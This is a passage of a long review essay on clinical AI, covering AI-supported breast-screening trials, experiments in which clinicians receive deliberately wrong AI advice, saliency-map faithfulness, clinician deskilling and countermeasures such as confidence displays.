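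Incomplete verification particularly understates the accuracy of a model that detects cancers radiologists miss. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in Aberdeen. A commercial model assessed the mammograms of 10,889 women alongside the usual two readers, and flagged 1,345 women whom the readers had cleared. On a second look, radiologists recalled 55 of them and found 11 cancers. A study that used the original readers' decisions as its reference would have counted all 1,345 flags as false alarms. Arbitration had already cleared four of the 11 women with cancer. The remaining 1,290 women had no further tests, so there may have been more cancers among them.

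The Swedish trial ScreenTrustMRI, published in November 2026, studied a similar group using MRI, a better instrument. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports that the trial randomised 1,315 women with negative mammograms but high AI risk scores to have an MRI scan or not. Over 27 months, 26.1 per 1,000 women without MRI had an interval cancer, an invasive tumour over 15 mm, or cancer in the lymph nodes, compared with 4.8 per 1,000 with MRI. If the groups were about equal in size, that is roughly 17 women against 3. Many of these tumours were probably already there when the mammogram was negative. Because every woman in the trial had a high score, it didn't test whether AI selects women for MRI better than another method would.

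The other gap is overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused the patient any problems. A biopsy can't show what cancerous cells would have done if left alone, so these cancers count as correct detections and raise the sensitivity calculated above.

### The MASAI trial

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) trial randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to standard double reading or AI-supported reading. The software, Transpara, gave each examination a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

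About 90% of examinations had a single reader, so 100 women needed about 110 readings instead of 200. This is a 45% reduction; the trial reported 44%.

An early safety check covered the first 80,033 women. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, reports that radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without, a difference that was not quite statistically significant. They recalled 2.2% of women with AI and 2.0% without, and the false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports a larger and clearly significant difference in detection in the full trial, with 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without.

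*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the final results in January 2026. The last three rows of the table are counts of women. Each group had about 53,000 women.

| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
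| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers that were invasive | 75 | 89 |
| Interval cancers over 2 cm or more advanced | 38 | 48 |
| Interval cancers of the more aggressive types | 43 | 59 |

The main question was whether removing nearly half of the readings would cause more cancers to be missed. Gommers and colleagues used a non-inferiority design, which tests whether a new method is no more than slightly worse than the old one. They decided in advance that AI-supported reading would pass if they could rule out an interval cancer rate more than 20% higher than with standard reading. The rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so AI-supported reading passed narrowly.

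A 20% increase would have meant about 19 more interval cancers among 53,000 women. Whether saving radiologists' time justifies that increase is a value judgement.

The trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. There were about 82 in the AI group and 93 in the other, and a gap at least that large would appear about four times in ten if AI made no difference. Science Media Centre España's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) says that AI-assisted screening "achieved a 12% reduction", which overstates the evidence. The lower counts of large and aggressive interval cancers are encouraging, but Gommers and colleagues report them only as descriptive results.

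The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant but is hard to interpret. Per 1,000 women, the AI group had 1.4 more cancers found at screening and only 0.2 fewer interval cancers. Even if interval cancers had stayed at 1.76, sensitivity would have risen to 6.4/(6.4 + 1.76), or 78%. Around two thirds of the improvement therefore comes from extra cancers that were not matched by a fall in interval cancers. Unless the excess is due to chance, these cancers would either have been found at the next screening, probably at a larger size, or never have caused symptoms.

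*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a July 2026 position paper by an expert panel, favours the first explanation because most of the extra cancers were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. The panel's view is supported by the rise in sensitivity for invasive cancers but not for in-situ ones, which haven't spread into surrounding tissue. But a small invasive cancer that hasn't reached the lymph nodes could also have been growing very slowly. The number of cancers found at the next screening would be better evidence, because a group whose cancers were found early should have fewer left to find.

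MASAI also can't separate the effect of the scores from the effect of the marks on the images. None of these results concerns deaths from breast cancer. Eisemann and colleagues add that earlier prospective studies, including MASAI, covered too narrow a range of sites, machines and radiologists for their results to generalise easily.

### Radiologists who chose when to use AI

Eisemann and colleagues' own study, PRAIM, was much more varied, covering 461,818 women, 119 radiologists and 12 sites in Germany, with mammography machines from five manufacturers. Some of the researchers worked for Vara, which makes the software.

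The software tagged 57% of examinations as "normal" and had a "safety net" for the most suspicious 1.5%. The radiologist first read the images without help, and an alert appeared only if the radiologist had seen nothing wrong. This order is a sensible protection against automation bias, because wrong scores can mislead even experienced radiologists.

Radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues say those cancers would otherwise have been missed, although the second reader might have caught some. No one can tell whether the radiologists were right to reject the other 1,156 alerts until interval cancers are counted. In the United States, a radiologist who wrongly rejected such an alert might have to justify the decision to a jury. Radiologists also found 20 cancers in examinations tagged "normal".

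The study wasn't randomised. Radiologists decided for each examination whether to use the AI viewer, and an examination joined the AI group if at least one of its two readers used it. They could see the "normal" tag in the case list before choosing. Some radiologists read the "normal" cases in the AI viewer, then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because the AI viewer initially couldn't enlarge all four images together. The AI group therefore got more of the easy cases, with 59% tagged "normal" against 53% in the control group, so the groups' results would have differed even if the software had been useless.

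Eisemann and colleagues called this "severe selection bias" and changed their planned analysis to adjust for the "normal" tag and for which radiologists read the images. The new analysis gives the most weight to examinations that could easily have ended up in either group.

| | AI, unadjusted | Control, unadjusted | AI, adjusted | Control, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 | 6.4 | 6.0 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
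| Recalls per 1,000 | 44.5 | 38.4 | 37.4 | 38.3 |
| PPV of a recall | 14.5% | 15.6% | 17.9% | 14.9% |

Radiologists found more cancers in the AI group with or without the adjustment, but the result for recalls depends entirely on it. In the raw data, women in the AI group were recalled more often, and a smaller share of those recalled had cancer. The adjustment is reasonable, since radiologists who recall many women may also have been more inclined to use the AI viewer. But PRAIM relies on a statistical model to correct for such differences, which MASAI dealt with through random assignment.

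To test that model, the researchers ran an analysis in which AI should have had no effect, and found a 0.8% difference in detection. They conclude that no bias remained. That is too confident, because the uncertainty ran from −9.9% to +11.6%, so bias could still explain much of the 17.6% increase in the main result. The AI group also had fewer high-grade invasive cancers (0.6 per 1,000 against 0.8). AI can't prevent a tumour that already exists at the time of the mammogram, so either this is chance, or AI-supported readers missed some, or the groups still differed.

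Overdiagnosis is a bigger worry in PRAIM than in MASAI. Of the 10 extra cancers detected per 10,000 women, 6 were ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), abnormal cells confined to a milk duct, which in some women never become invasive. Detection of DCIS rose by 68%, while the 8% rise in invasive cancers could be due to chance. Eisemann and colleagues acknowledge the problem but call for "urgent efforts" to put AI into screening guidelines. Their minimum follow-up was 200 days, too short to learn much about interval cancers.

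### Results from other programmes

Screening with AI also detected about one extra cancer per 1,000 women elsewhere. De Vries and colleagues found this in Aberdeen, although an IT fault had kept the images of 29% of the women from reaching the model, and the model's exclusion criteria ruled out another tenth of the examinations. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that in Denmark's Capital Region, which already uses AI routinely, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 and false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%. These figures compare periods before and after AI was introduced, so other changes may have contributed.

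A Spanish study published in March 2026 left low-risk mammograms to AI software alone. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that radiologists read about a third of the examinations. Cancer detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000, according to the abstract reproduced by France's Institut national du cancer. But while radiologists had less to read, more women were called back for further tests. Recalls rose by 14.8%, and the strategy failed its non-inferiority test on that measure.

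*Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) pooled 13 studies with about a million screenings and found no overall change in detection (a ratio of 1.01). This doesn't really contradict MASAI. Some of the studies were retrospective, and in a retrospective study a cancer that AI flags can't be counted if nobody looked for it at the time. The studies also used AI in different ways, and a programme that replaces one of its two readers with software may aim only to maintain detection.

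There is also a large gap between the cancers the software flags and those that screening then finds. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports that the version of Transpara used in MASAI gave its top score to 45% of Norwegian interval cancers at the screening before diagnosis. In MASAI, examinations with a top score got a second reader, yet interval cancers fell by only an estimated 12%. A top score is weak evidence by itself, because about one examination in ten gets one and most of those women have no cancer, so radiologists have to decide which top scores to trust. A newer version of the software did no better on interval cancers.

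### Who pays for each error, and for waiting

A woman whose cancer the programme misses may find it later, when it is larger and harder to treat. A woman recalled needlessly has days of worry, more imaging and sometimes a biopsy. About 15 in 1,000 women in MASAI and 33 in 1,000 in PRAIM's adjusted control group were recalled needlessly, so the country a woman lives in may affect her risk of this more than whether her programme uses AI. An overdiagnosed woman may have surgery she didn't need, and will probably believe that screening saved her life. The shortage of radiologists affects both the programme's staff and patients with other illnesses who are waiting for someone to read their scans.

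In Aberdeen, the second look at flagged cases found 11 cancers and caused 44 false alarms, or four false alarms for each cancer. In the British survey described earlier, the public weighed a missed cancer about ten times as heavily as a false alarm. By that standard, the extra recalls were worthwhile if at least five of the 11 cancers would have done harm, leaving aside the harm of treating the others unnecessarily.

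Not using a model that works also harms patients, but nobody can identify them. A woman can't know that AI would have caught her cancer, and a hospital is unlikely to investigate whether software it didn't buy would have found it. The harm therefore has to be estimated from trials. Britain carries out about 2.1 million breast screenings a year, which help prevent around 1,300 deaths, according to the UK government's *World leading AI trial to tackle breast cancer launched*. Finding one extra cancer per 1,000 screenings would mean about 2,100 more found each year. MASAI's best estimate for interval cancers would mean about 440 fewer a year, with a range from 1,300 fewer to 670 more. Britain screens women every three years, so its true figures would differ. Waiting to use AI probably harms patients, but the trial can't rule out that waiting prevents harm.

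The saving in staff time is easier to estimate, and smaller than the percentages suggest. Double reading of 2.1 million screenings takes 4.2 million readings. At the average of 59 seconds per reading that de Vries and colleagues cite, cutting 44% of them would save about 30,000 hours a year, or roughly 20 full-time posts. That fits the warning in the Royal College of Radiologists' response, *'Real potential but not a quick fix'*, that AI won't meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

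Britain has chosen to test AI-assisted breast screening further. *More work to do before we know if AI is safe* (UK National Screening Committee, 2021) reported a review that found people were still better than AI at spotting possible cancers, so caution made sense then. A trial called EDITH began in Cambridgeshire in November 2026. According to Zhang's (2026) report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验*, the health service will change its practice only if AI-assisted reading proves as safe and effective as the current method.

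The trial is planned to include 660,000 women at about 30 centres, according to its registration, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025). Each day's clinic is assigned at random to standard double reading, to AI as the second reader, or to AI that sorts images for reading by one person or two, much as in MASAI. At least one person reads every image. This seems a good compromise between waiting and full deployment, because two thirds of the participants get AI-assisted reading while the trial gathers evidence.

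EDITH's first analysis will check for at least one extra cancer per 1,000 women and no more than two extra recalls. A system that found one extra harmless cancer per 1,000 could pass both tests. Data on interval cancers would help to reveal this, but they come only in the final analysis. Since the last women are due to join in November 2028 and researchers need about three years of follow-up, those results are unlikely before late 2031.

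## Experiments in which clinicians receive wrong AI advice

In MASAI, PRAIM and EDITH, at least one radiologist reads every mammogram, whatever score the software gives it. Most hospitals that use AI similarly have a clinician make the final decision and expect them to catch the model's mistakes. Large trials measure how well clinicians and software do together, but they don't show how clinicians respond when the software is wrong. Researchers have studied this by deliberately giving clinicians wrong advice.

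### Wrong scores on mammograms

Radiologists summarise a mammogram with a category from BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists chose categories for 50 mammograms with the help of suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. The researchers had set the suggestions themselves, making the first 10 correct to build trust and 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

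| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* reports that even the most experienced group of radiologists, who averaged more than 15 years of practice, chose the wrong category more than half the time when the AI suggested a wrong one. Inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow suggested categories that were too high, which in practice would lead to needless tests.

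This is strong evidence of automation bias, but the table probably exaggerates the size of the effect. The radiologists saw a suggestion for every mammogram, so we don't know how they would have done alone, and the correct suggestions may have raised the figures in the middle column. *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that an error rate of 12 in 40 is far higher than in real systems, and that no patient depended on the readings.

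A smaller experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, did include readings without AI. Nine readers looked at 20 brain scans with and without software that marks aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery. When the software marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, the share of readings that called the scan unremarkable fell from 63% to 23% among inexperienced readers and from 60% to 47% among moderately experienced ones. It stayed at 63% among very experienced readers. Each figure comes from only 30 readings, so these results don't show that experience protects completely, especially given the mammogram results.

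Software can also mislead clinicians by failing to flag disease. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers assessed 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. For cancers the software missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without AI and 39% with it. The study was small and deliberately included many errors. If the effect is real, it matters for programmes like MASAI, where a low AI score also means that only one radiologist looks at the images.

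People defer to human advisers too. The same review cites an experiment in which identical wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether the researchers attributed it to an AI system or to a human expert. Distrusting AI doesn't seem to help much. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, in research that the computer scientist Marzyeh Ghassemi presented in 2020, experts rated advice as less reliable if they thought it came from AI, but it influenced them just as much.

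### A deliberately biased model

Many developers and regulators hope that explanations will help clinicians notice a model's errors. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested this with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Participants saw descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays and laboratory results, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a long-term lung disease) was a cause in each case.

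The participants assessed two patients without AI, then six with it. For three of the six, the advice came from a standard model, and for the other three it came from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model predicted pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over, and another predicted heart failure in patients who were overweight. Half of the participants also saw a heat map showing which parts of the X-ray the model had used.

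| Advice | Accuracy without heat maps | Accuracy with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% | |
| Standard model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy about four times as much as the standard model raised it. If a hospital's model were biased for a fifth of its patients and behaved like the standard model for the rest, the two effects would cancel out. According to The Hospitalist, most of the lost accuracy was in specificity, which means clinicians accepted diagnoses of diseases the patients didn't have.

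Showing clinicians heat maps recovered only 2.3 of the 11.3 percentage points of accuracy lost, although the maps should have been a clear warning. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* shows a map from the age-based model that highlights bones and nothing in the lungs, because bone density falls with age. For heart failure, the maps highlighted body fat, one of the researchers told Axios in *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023).

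Jabbour and colleagues conclude that explanations did not mitigate the harm, but their data are a little less decisive. The confidence interval for the improvement runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the heat maps might have made the harm slightly worse or prevented more than half of it. These maps were unusually obvious, and maps used in practice would probably help less.

### How software produces an explanation

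A heat map is a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the model has given its output. The simplest method calculates each pixel's gradient, which is how much the model's score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. The map shows the pixels with the largest gradients. Interpretable models, such as the pneumonia curves described earlier, don't need post-hoc explanations.

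Grad-CAM, a widely used alternative, works with the last layer of the network that still keeps track of position in the image. This layer contains many small grids, each of which responds to a different visual pattern. The software combines them as

$$M = \max\Big(0, \sum_k \alpha_k A_k\Big)$$

where $A_k$ is one of the grids and $\alpha_k$ is the average effect on the score of a small increase in that grid's values. Patterns that raise the score get a positive weight, and the maximum removes any part of the map that would count against the diagnosis. The software then stretches $M$ over the original image. The Decoder reports that in one test on chest X-rays, the maps had 14 by 14 cells and the images about 2,000 by 2,000 pixels. One cell therefore covered a square more than 140 pixels wide, which is far too coarse to outline a small nodule.

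LIME and SHAP change a model's inputs without examining its internal workings. LIME hides different patches of an image, records how the score changes, and fits a simple formula to the results. SHAP divides a prediction among the inputs, which is called feature attribution. For example, a model might predict a 10% risk for a patient with neither fever nor low oxygen, 20% with fever alone, 30% with low oxygen alone and 60% with both. Fever adds 10 percentage points if SHAP counts it first and 30 if it counts it second, so SHAP attributes the average, 20 points, to fever. Low oxygen adds 20 or 40 points, so it gets 30. The two attributions add up to the full rise from 10% to 60%.

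All these methods describe the model's calculation without assessing whether it makes medical sense. SHAP would correctly show that asthma lowered a patient's predicted risk in the old pneumonia model.

### Tests of faithfulness

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) defines an explanation as faithful if it identifies everything in the image that substantially influenced the output and nothing else. A saliency map can look convincing without being faithful. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced a trained network's internal numbers with random ones, starting from the last layer and working back. This destroys what the network has learned, so a faithful map should change completely. Maps from two methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, hardly changed. They resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines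 in an image without using the network.

In a second test, the researchers trained networks on images whose labels they had shuffled, so the networks could only memorise the answers. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the image. Plain gradients and ordinary Grad-CAM passed both tests, but passing shows only that a map depends on what the network learned.

Another approach is to remove the highlighted parts and see how much the output changes. However, an X-ray with blanked-out patches is unlike the images in the training data, and the output may change for that reason alone. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* cites a study by Hooker and colleagues, who also retrained the models after removing the highlighted parts, and found that several methods did little better than a random ranking of pixels.

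Researchers also compare heat maps with radiologists' markings. A 2022 benchmark tested seven heat-map methods on ten chest conditions. All of its press coverage, including Harvard Medical School's *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform*, stressed how far the maps fell short of the experts. But a mismatch doesn't prove that a map is unfaithful to the network. If a network detects a collapsed lung from the presence of a chest drain, a faithful map should highlight the drain.

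Clinicians mainly need to know whether a strange-looking saliency map means the output is wrong. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) tested this in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* They trained two networks on the NIH's ChestX-ray14 images and ran them on X-rays from the NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. Between 47% and 66% of the networks' positive outputs were wrong, depending on the network and the site. The researchers then measured how strongly each saliency map concentrated on the chest, and whether this separated right outputs from wrong ones. The table gives the AUROC for one network. "Confidence" is how far the network's score was above its decision threshold.

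| Site | Map concentrated on the chest | Network's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.484 | 0.646 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 |

The maps were useless at two sites and somewhat informative at the third, where confidence still did better. Adding the maps to an error detector based on confidence never improved its AUROC by more than 0.011. It made this network's detector worse in Hanoi, because more concentrated maps accompanied wrong outputs slightly more often at the NIH but less often in Hanoi.

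Label noise may explain part of that reversal. The NIH labels came from reports, so some of the outputs counted as wrong were probably right. The measure is also cruder than a radiologist's judgement. A map centred on a chest drain would have scored well, since the drain is inside the chest. A person might therefore find the maps more useful than this test suggests, but Jabbour and colleagues' results give little reason to expect it.

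The clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment failed to notice the bias even though the heat maps showed it, so unfaithful maps can't be the explanation. Jabbour told her university that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to convey. Someone who sees a bright patch over the ribs may not realize that the model is responding to the patient's age, and may assume that it has found a subtle sign or that heat maps are always a bit off. The second assumption would often be correct. On X-rays where radiologists had marked the finding, the brightest point of Chapagai and colleagues' better maps fell within the marked area only 57.5% of the time, compared with 88.8% for other radiologists' markings. Clinicians may also have missed the bias because the diagnosis was believable, since many 80-year-olds with respiratory failure do have pneumonia. Jabbour's experiment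 wasn't designed to determine which of these reasons was responsible.

### False reassurance and the defence of explanations

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in 2021 that explanations like these offer a "false hope". According to *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025), they argued that explanations can help someone study a model's general behaviour over many patients, but that the user usually can't tell whether the explanation of a single output is sensible and has to fall back on intuition. For example, if the heat map covers the diseased part of a lung, the doctor feels reassured, although the model may have reacted to something else in the same place.

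Ghassemi warned in her 2020 talk that explanations could make doctors trust a model more without making it more accurate. She cited an experiment in which people were less likely to catch a model's obvious errors when they could see its formula than when the model was opaque. This result is also a problem for supporters of interpretable models, because the formula described the model exactly. Babic and colleagues make a related argument about opaque models, saying that explanations added afterwards give users "ersatz understanding", according to HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*.

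Cinà and colleagues accept many of these criticisms but think they prove less than they seem to. They point out that researchers often misuse p-values, yet nobody concludes that science should give up significance tests. They recommend better training and better methods. They also argue that researchers need not choose between explaining a model and testing it in trials. Trials are slow and expensive, so explanations help if they let developers discard a clinically implausible model before running one.

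Their best argument is that the problem with explaining predictions for single patients mostly concerns images. A pixel has no meaning by itself, so nobody can be sure that a highlighted kidney means the model recognised a kidney. But if SHAP shows that a prediction from a patient's record depended on glucose and body mass index, a doctor knows what those are and can judge whether they should matter. A doctor who saw asthma listed as a reason for a low risk of death would have good reason to be suspicious, and could report a problem that also affects other patients.

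That is plausible, though Cinà and colleagues cite no trial in which it prevented errors. It also depends on the flaw looking strange, which the flaw in the care-management model did not. The two sides are closer than their titles suggest, since Ghassemi also wants explanations used in audits, where they seem to be most useful. A developer who looks at hundreds of heat maps may notice that many highlight chest drains, and doesn't have to decide about a patient within minutes. At the bedside, the evidence so far favours showing the model's confidence rather than a heat map.

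### Errors planted in a chatbot's advice

Language models produce explanations in fluent sentences, which may be more persuasive than a coloured patch. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. The researchers gave one group the recommendations unchanged and put deliberate errors into three of the six for the other group.

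Physicians who received error-free AI recommendations scored 84.9% on a test of diagnostic reasoning, while those who received flawed ones scored 73.3%. The gap was 14 percentage points after adjustment (confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Physicians with flawed recommendations named the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for those with error-free recommendations.

These averages include the three cases with good advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the errors lowered scores on the other three by an average of about 28 points. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice was probably larger. As in the mammogram experiment, though, no group worked without AI, so part of the gap may come from good advice helping the first group. The course didn't fully protect doctors from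 wrong advice, but the trial included no untrained physicians, who might have done even worse.

Wrong AI advice can change how doctors manage patients even when it barely affects how they read images, so a study that measures only image reading can miss most of the harm. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation, residents in breast imaging received misleading risk estimates from a language model. Their BI-RADS scores got only slightly worse, possibly by chance. But in 19.4% of the cases where they chose the right category, they still changed their plan for the patient to follow the wrong estimate.

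One trial in real clinics found no such effect. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's assessment with those of doctors who didn't. A classifier could barely tell the two sets of notes apart, and there were no significant differences in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. The paper calls this "compelling evidence" that doctors weren't copying the chatbot. That claim is too strong, because if the chatbot usually agreed with what the doctors would have written anyway, the notes would look similar even if doctors copied it. The comparison also covers all patients together, so it can't show what happened when the chatbot was wrong.

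### Good advice that doctors ignore

Clinicians often don't benefit from AI even when it is right, so the problem is not simply that they trust it too much. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomised 50 physicians to work through difficult written cases with either their usual reference sources or those sources plus GPT-4. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

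So the physicians had access to much better answers than their own and made little use of them. They may have asked poor questions, or dismissed answers that contradicted their first impression, but the trial didn't test why. GPT-4 is an old model by 2026, and results since then have been mixed. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a later trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved physicians' performance, and work suggesting that training doctors could lead to larger gains.

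Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues found in a 2023 experiment that access to AI predictions didn't consistently improve professional radiologists' diagnoses, partly because the radiologists gave the predictions too little weight compared with their own reading. The radiologists also treated the predictions as independent of their own judgment, although the two were correlated. The researchers concluded that it would usually be better to assign a case to either the radiologist or the AI than to both.

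All these results can be described as clinicians underestimating how often AI fails or as clinicians misjudging when to trust it. The two descriptions suggest different remedies.

Suppose a doctor is right in 75 of 100 cases and a model is right in 90, and their mistakes are independent. Changing how much the doctor trusts the model in general only moves the doctor's score between 75, for never following it, and 90, for always following it. Following it in a randomly chosen half of the cases gives 82 or 83. The doctor can do better than the model only by learning when it is wrong, and a doctor who always knew this would get 97 or 98 cases right.

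"Misjudging when to trust" describes the evidence better than underrating failure does. Both fit the mammogram and chatbot experiments, but underrating failure can't explain why physicians with GPT-4 did so much worse than GPT-4 alone. If so, telling clinicians to be more sceptical would lead them to reject some good advice along with some bad, and they could lose a lot by rejecting good advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review, describes a study of 223 health professionals in which correct AI support multiplied the chance of a right decision by ten (presumably the odds, since no accuracy above 10% can rise tenfold), while incorrect support pushed accuracy below its usual level.

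No experiment described here measured both kinds of mistake in the same doctors at realistic error rates, so the balance between them in practice is unknown. PRAIM's radiologists rejected safety-net alerts for some women, and following up those women might eventually provide some evidence.

### Colonoscopy after AI exposure

A clinician who relies on AI may also become worse at working without it. The main evidence comes from a 2025 study of colonoscopy by Budzyń and colleagues. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A common measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that software that marks possible adenomas on the screen raised this rate from 40.4% to 54.8% in one randomised trial and from 20.3%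 to 29.1% in another.

Budzyń and colleagues studied colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI at four Polish centres. The doctors performed 795 in the three months before the centres introduced the AI software and 648 in the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and a fall remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors.

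This is a worrying result from doctors who were already skilled, but it is weak evidence that they lost skill. The study didn't randomly assign examinations to the two periods, so a seasonal change or a different mix of patients could have lowered the rate. In particular, once doctors had the software, they may have left it off for patients who seemed less likely to have adenomas. Even if the software caused the drop, the doctors may have been paying less attention, which could be easier to reverse than a loss of ability. The study also doesn't show whether the effect lasts or happens in other specialties.

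If AI raises adenoma detection by 9 to 14 points when it is on, and detection falls by 6 points when it is off, doctors who use it for more than about 40% of their patients would still find adenomas in more patients overall. This estimate mixes results from different countries, and most of the extra adenomas in the first trial were small. The patients who lose out are those whose hospital has no such software, or whose examination takes place when it isn't working. Gitau raises a longer-term concern that pathologists who leave routine bone marrow cells to a model may lose the practice they need to notice when it is wrong. Hospitals could check for this by having staff do some cases without AI and tracking the results.

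### Countermeasures

According to RSNA, Dratsch suggests showing users the system's confidence level, teaching them how it reaches its results, and making them feel accountable for their decisions. The mammogram experiment tested none of these. Radiologists in it could switch a heat map on and off, but this was not enough to keep wrong advice from misleading them.

The best test so far of showing clinicians an AI's uncertainty is *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial with 72 physicians who had AI training. They worked on six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and the researchers had again planted errors in the advice for three. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmarks, plus an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each case. The researchers averaged each rating from three language models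 of different families. Physicians who saw this information scored 7.6 points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

This is encouraging because the traffic light addresses the right problem, which is knowing which advice to doubt. Still, the trial can't separate the light's effect from that of the benchmark figure. The ratings may also be less accurate in a clinic than they were in the trial. The researchers had inserted the errors, so three other models had a good chance of detecting them. When a language model makes a mistake of its own, other models may make the same one, and the light would then be green. A trial using ChatGPT's natural mistakes would be more informative.

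Another safeguard is to ask clinicians to commit to a judgement before they see the output. PRAIM's safety net worked this way, but the study didn't compare this order with any other, so it can't show how much the order helped. Committing first rules out the time savings that come from using software to decide which images need less attention. However, if the system stores both the first and the final answer, a hospital can count how often clinicians changed a wrong answer to a right one after seeing the output, and how often they did the reverse.

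A third option is to divide the cases between the model and physicians. *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* studied chest X-rays for acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe form of lung failure. The model was often more accurate when physicians were unsure, and physicians were more accurate when the model's confidence was low. In the best strategy, the model read each X-ray first and passed the ones on which its confidence was low to a physician. This beat both the physicians and the model working alone.

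That form of abstention spares doctors from judging the model's advice, but it depends on the model's confidence being a good guide to when it might be wrong. In Chapagai and colleagues' Hanoi data, 56.6% of one network's positive outputs were false, as were 42.1% of the half in which it was most confident. If a hospital let such a model handle its confident cases alone, no clinician would see those errors.

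## Language models judged by doctors' ratings

In the experiments with planted errors, the researchers knew which advice was wrong because they had written it. Nobody has an answer key when a language model answers a new question in several paragraphs. The answer may name the right diagnosis but leave out a warning and suggest an unsuitable dose, and a single right-or-wrong label doesn't show which parts are wrong. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) tested a language model on the records of British general practice patients. The model recognised every patient whose medication had a problem, but it got all the problems and remedies right for only 46.9% of patients.

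The ground truth for free text is usually a doctor's rating. Sometimes doctors grade the answers themselves. For large tests, they more often write a rubric of scoring criteria in advance, and another language model checks each answer against it.

### HealthBench

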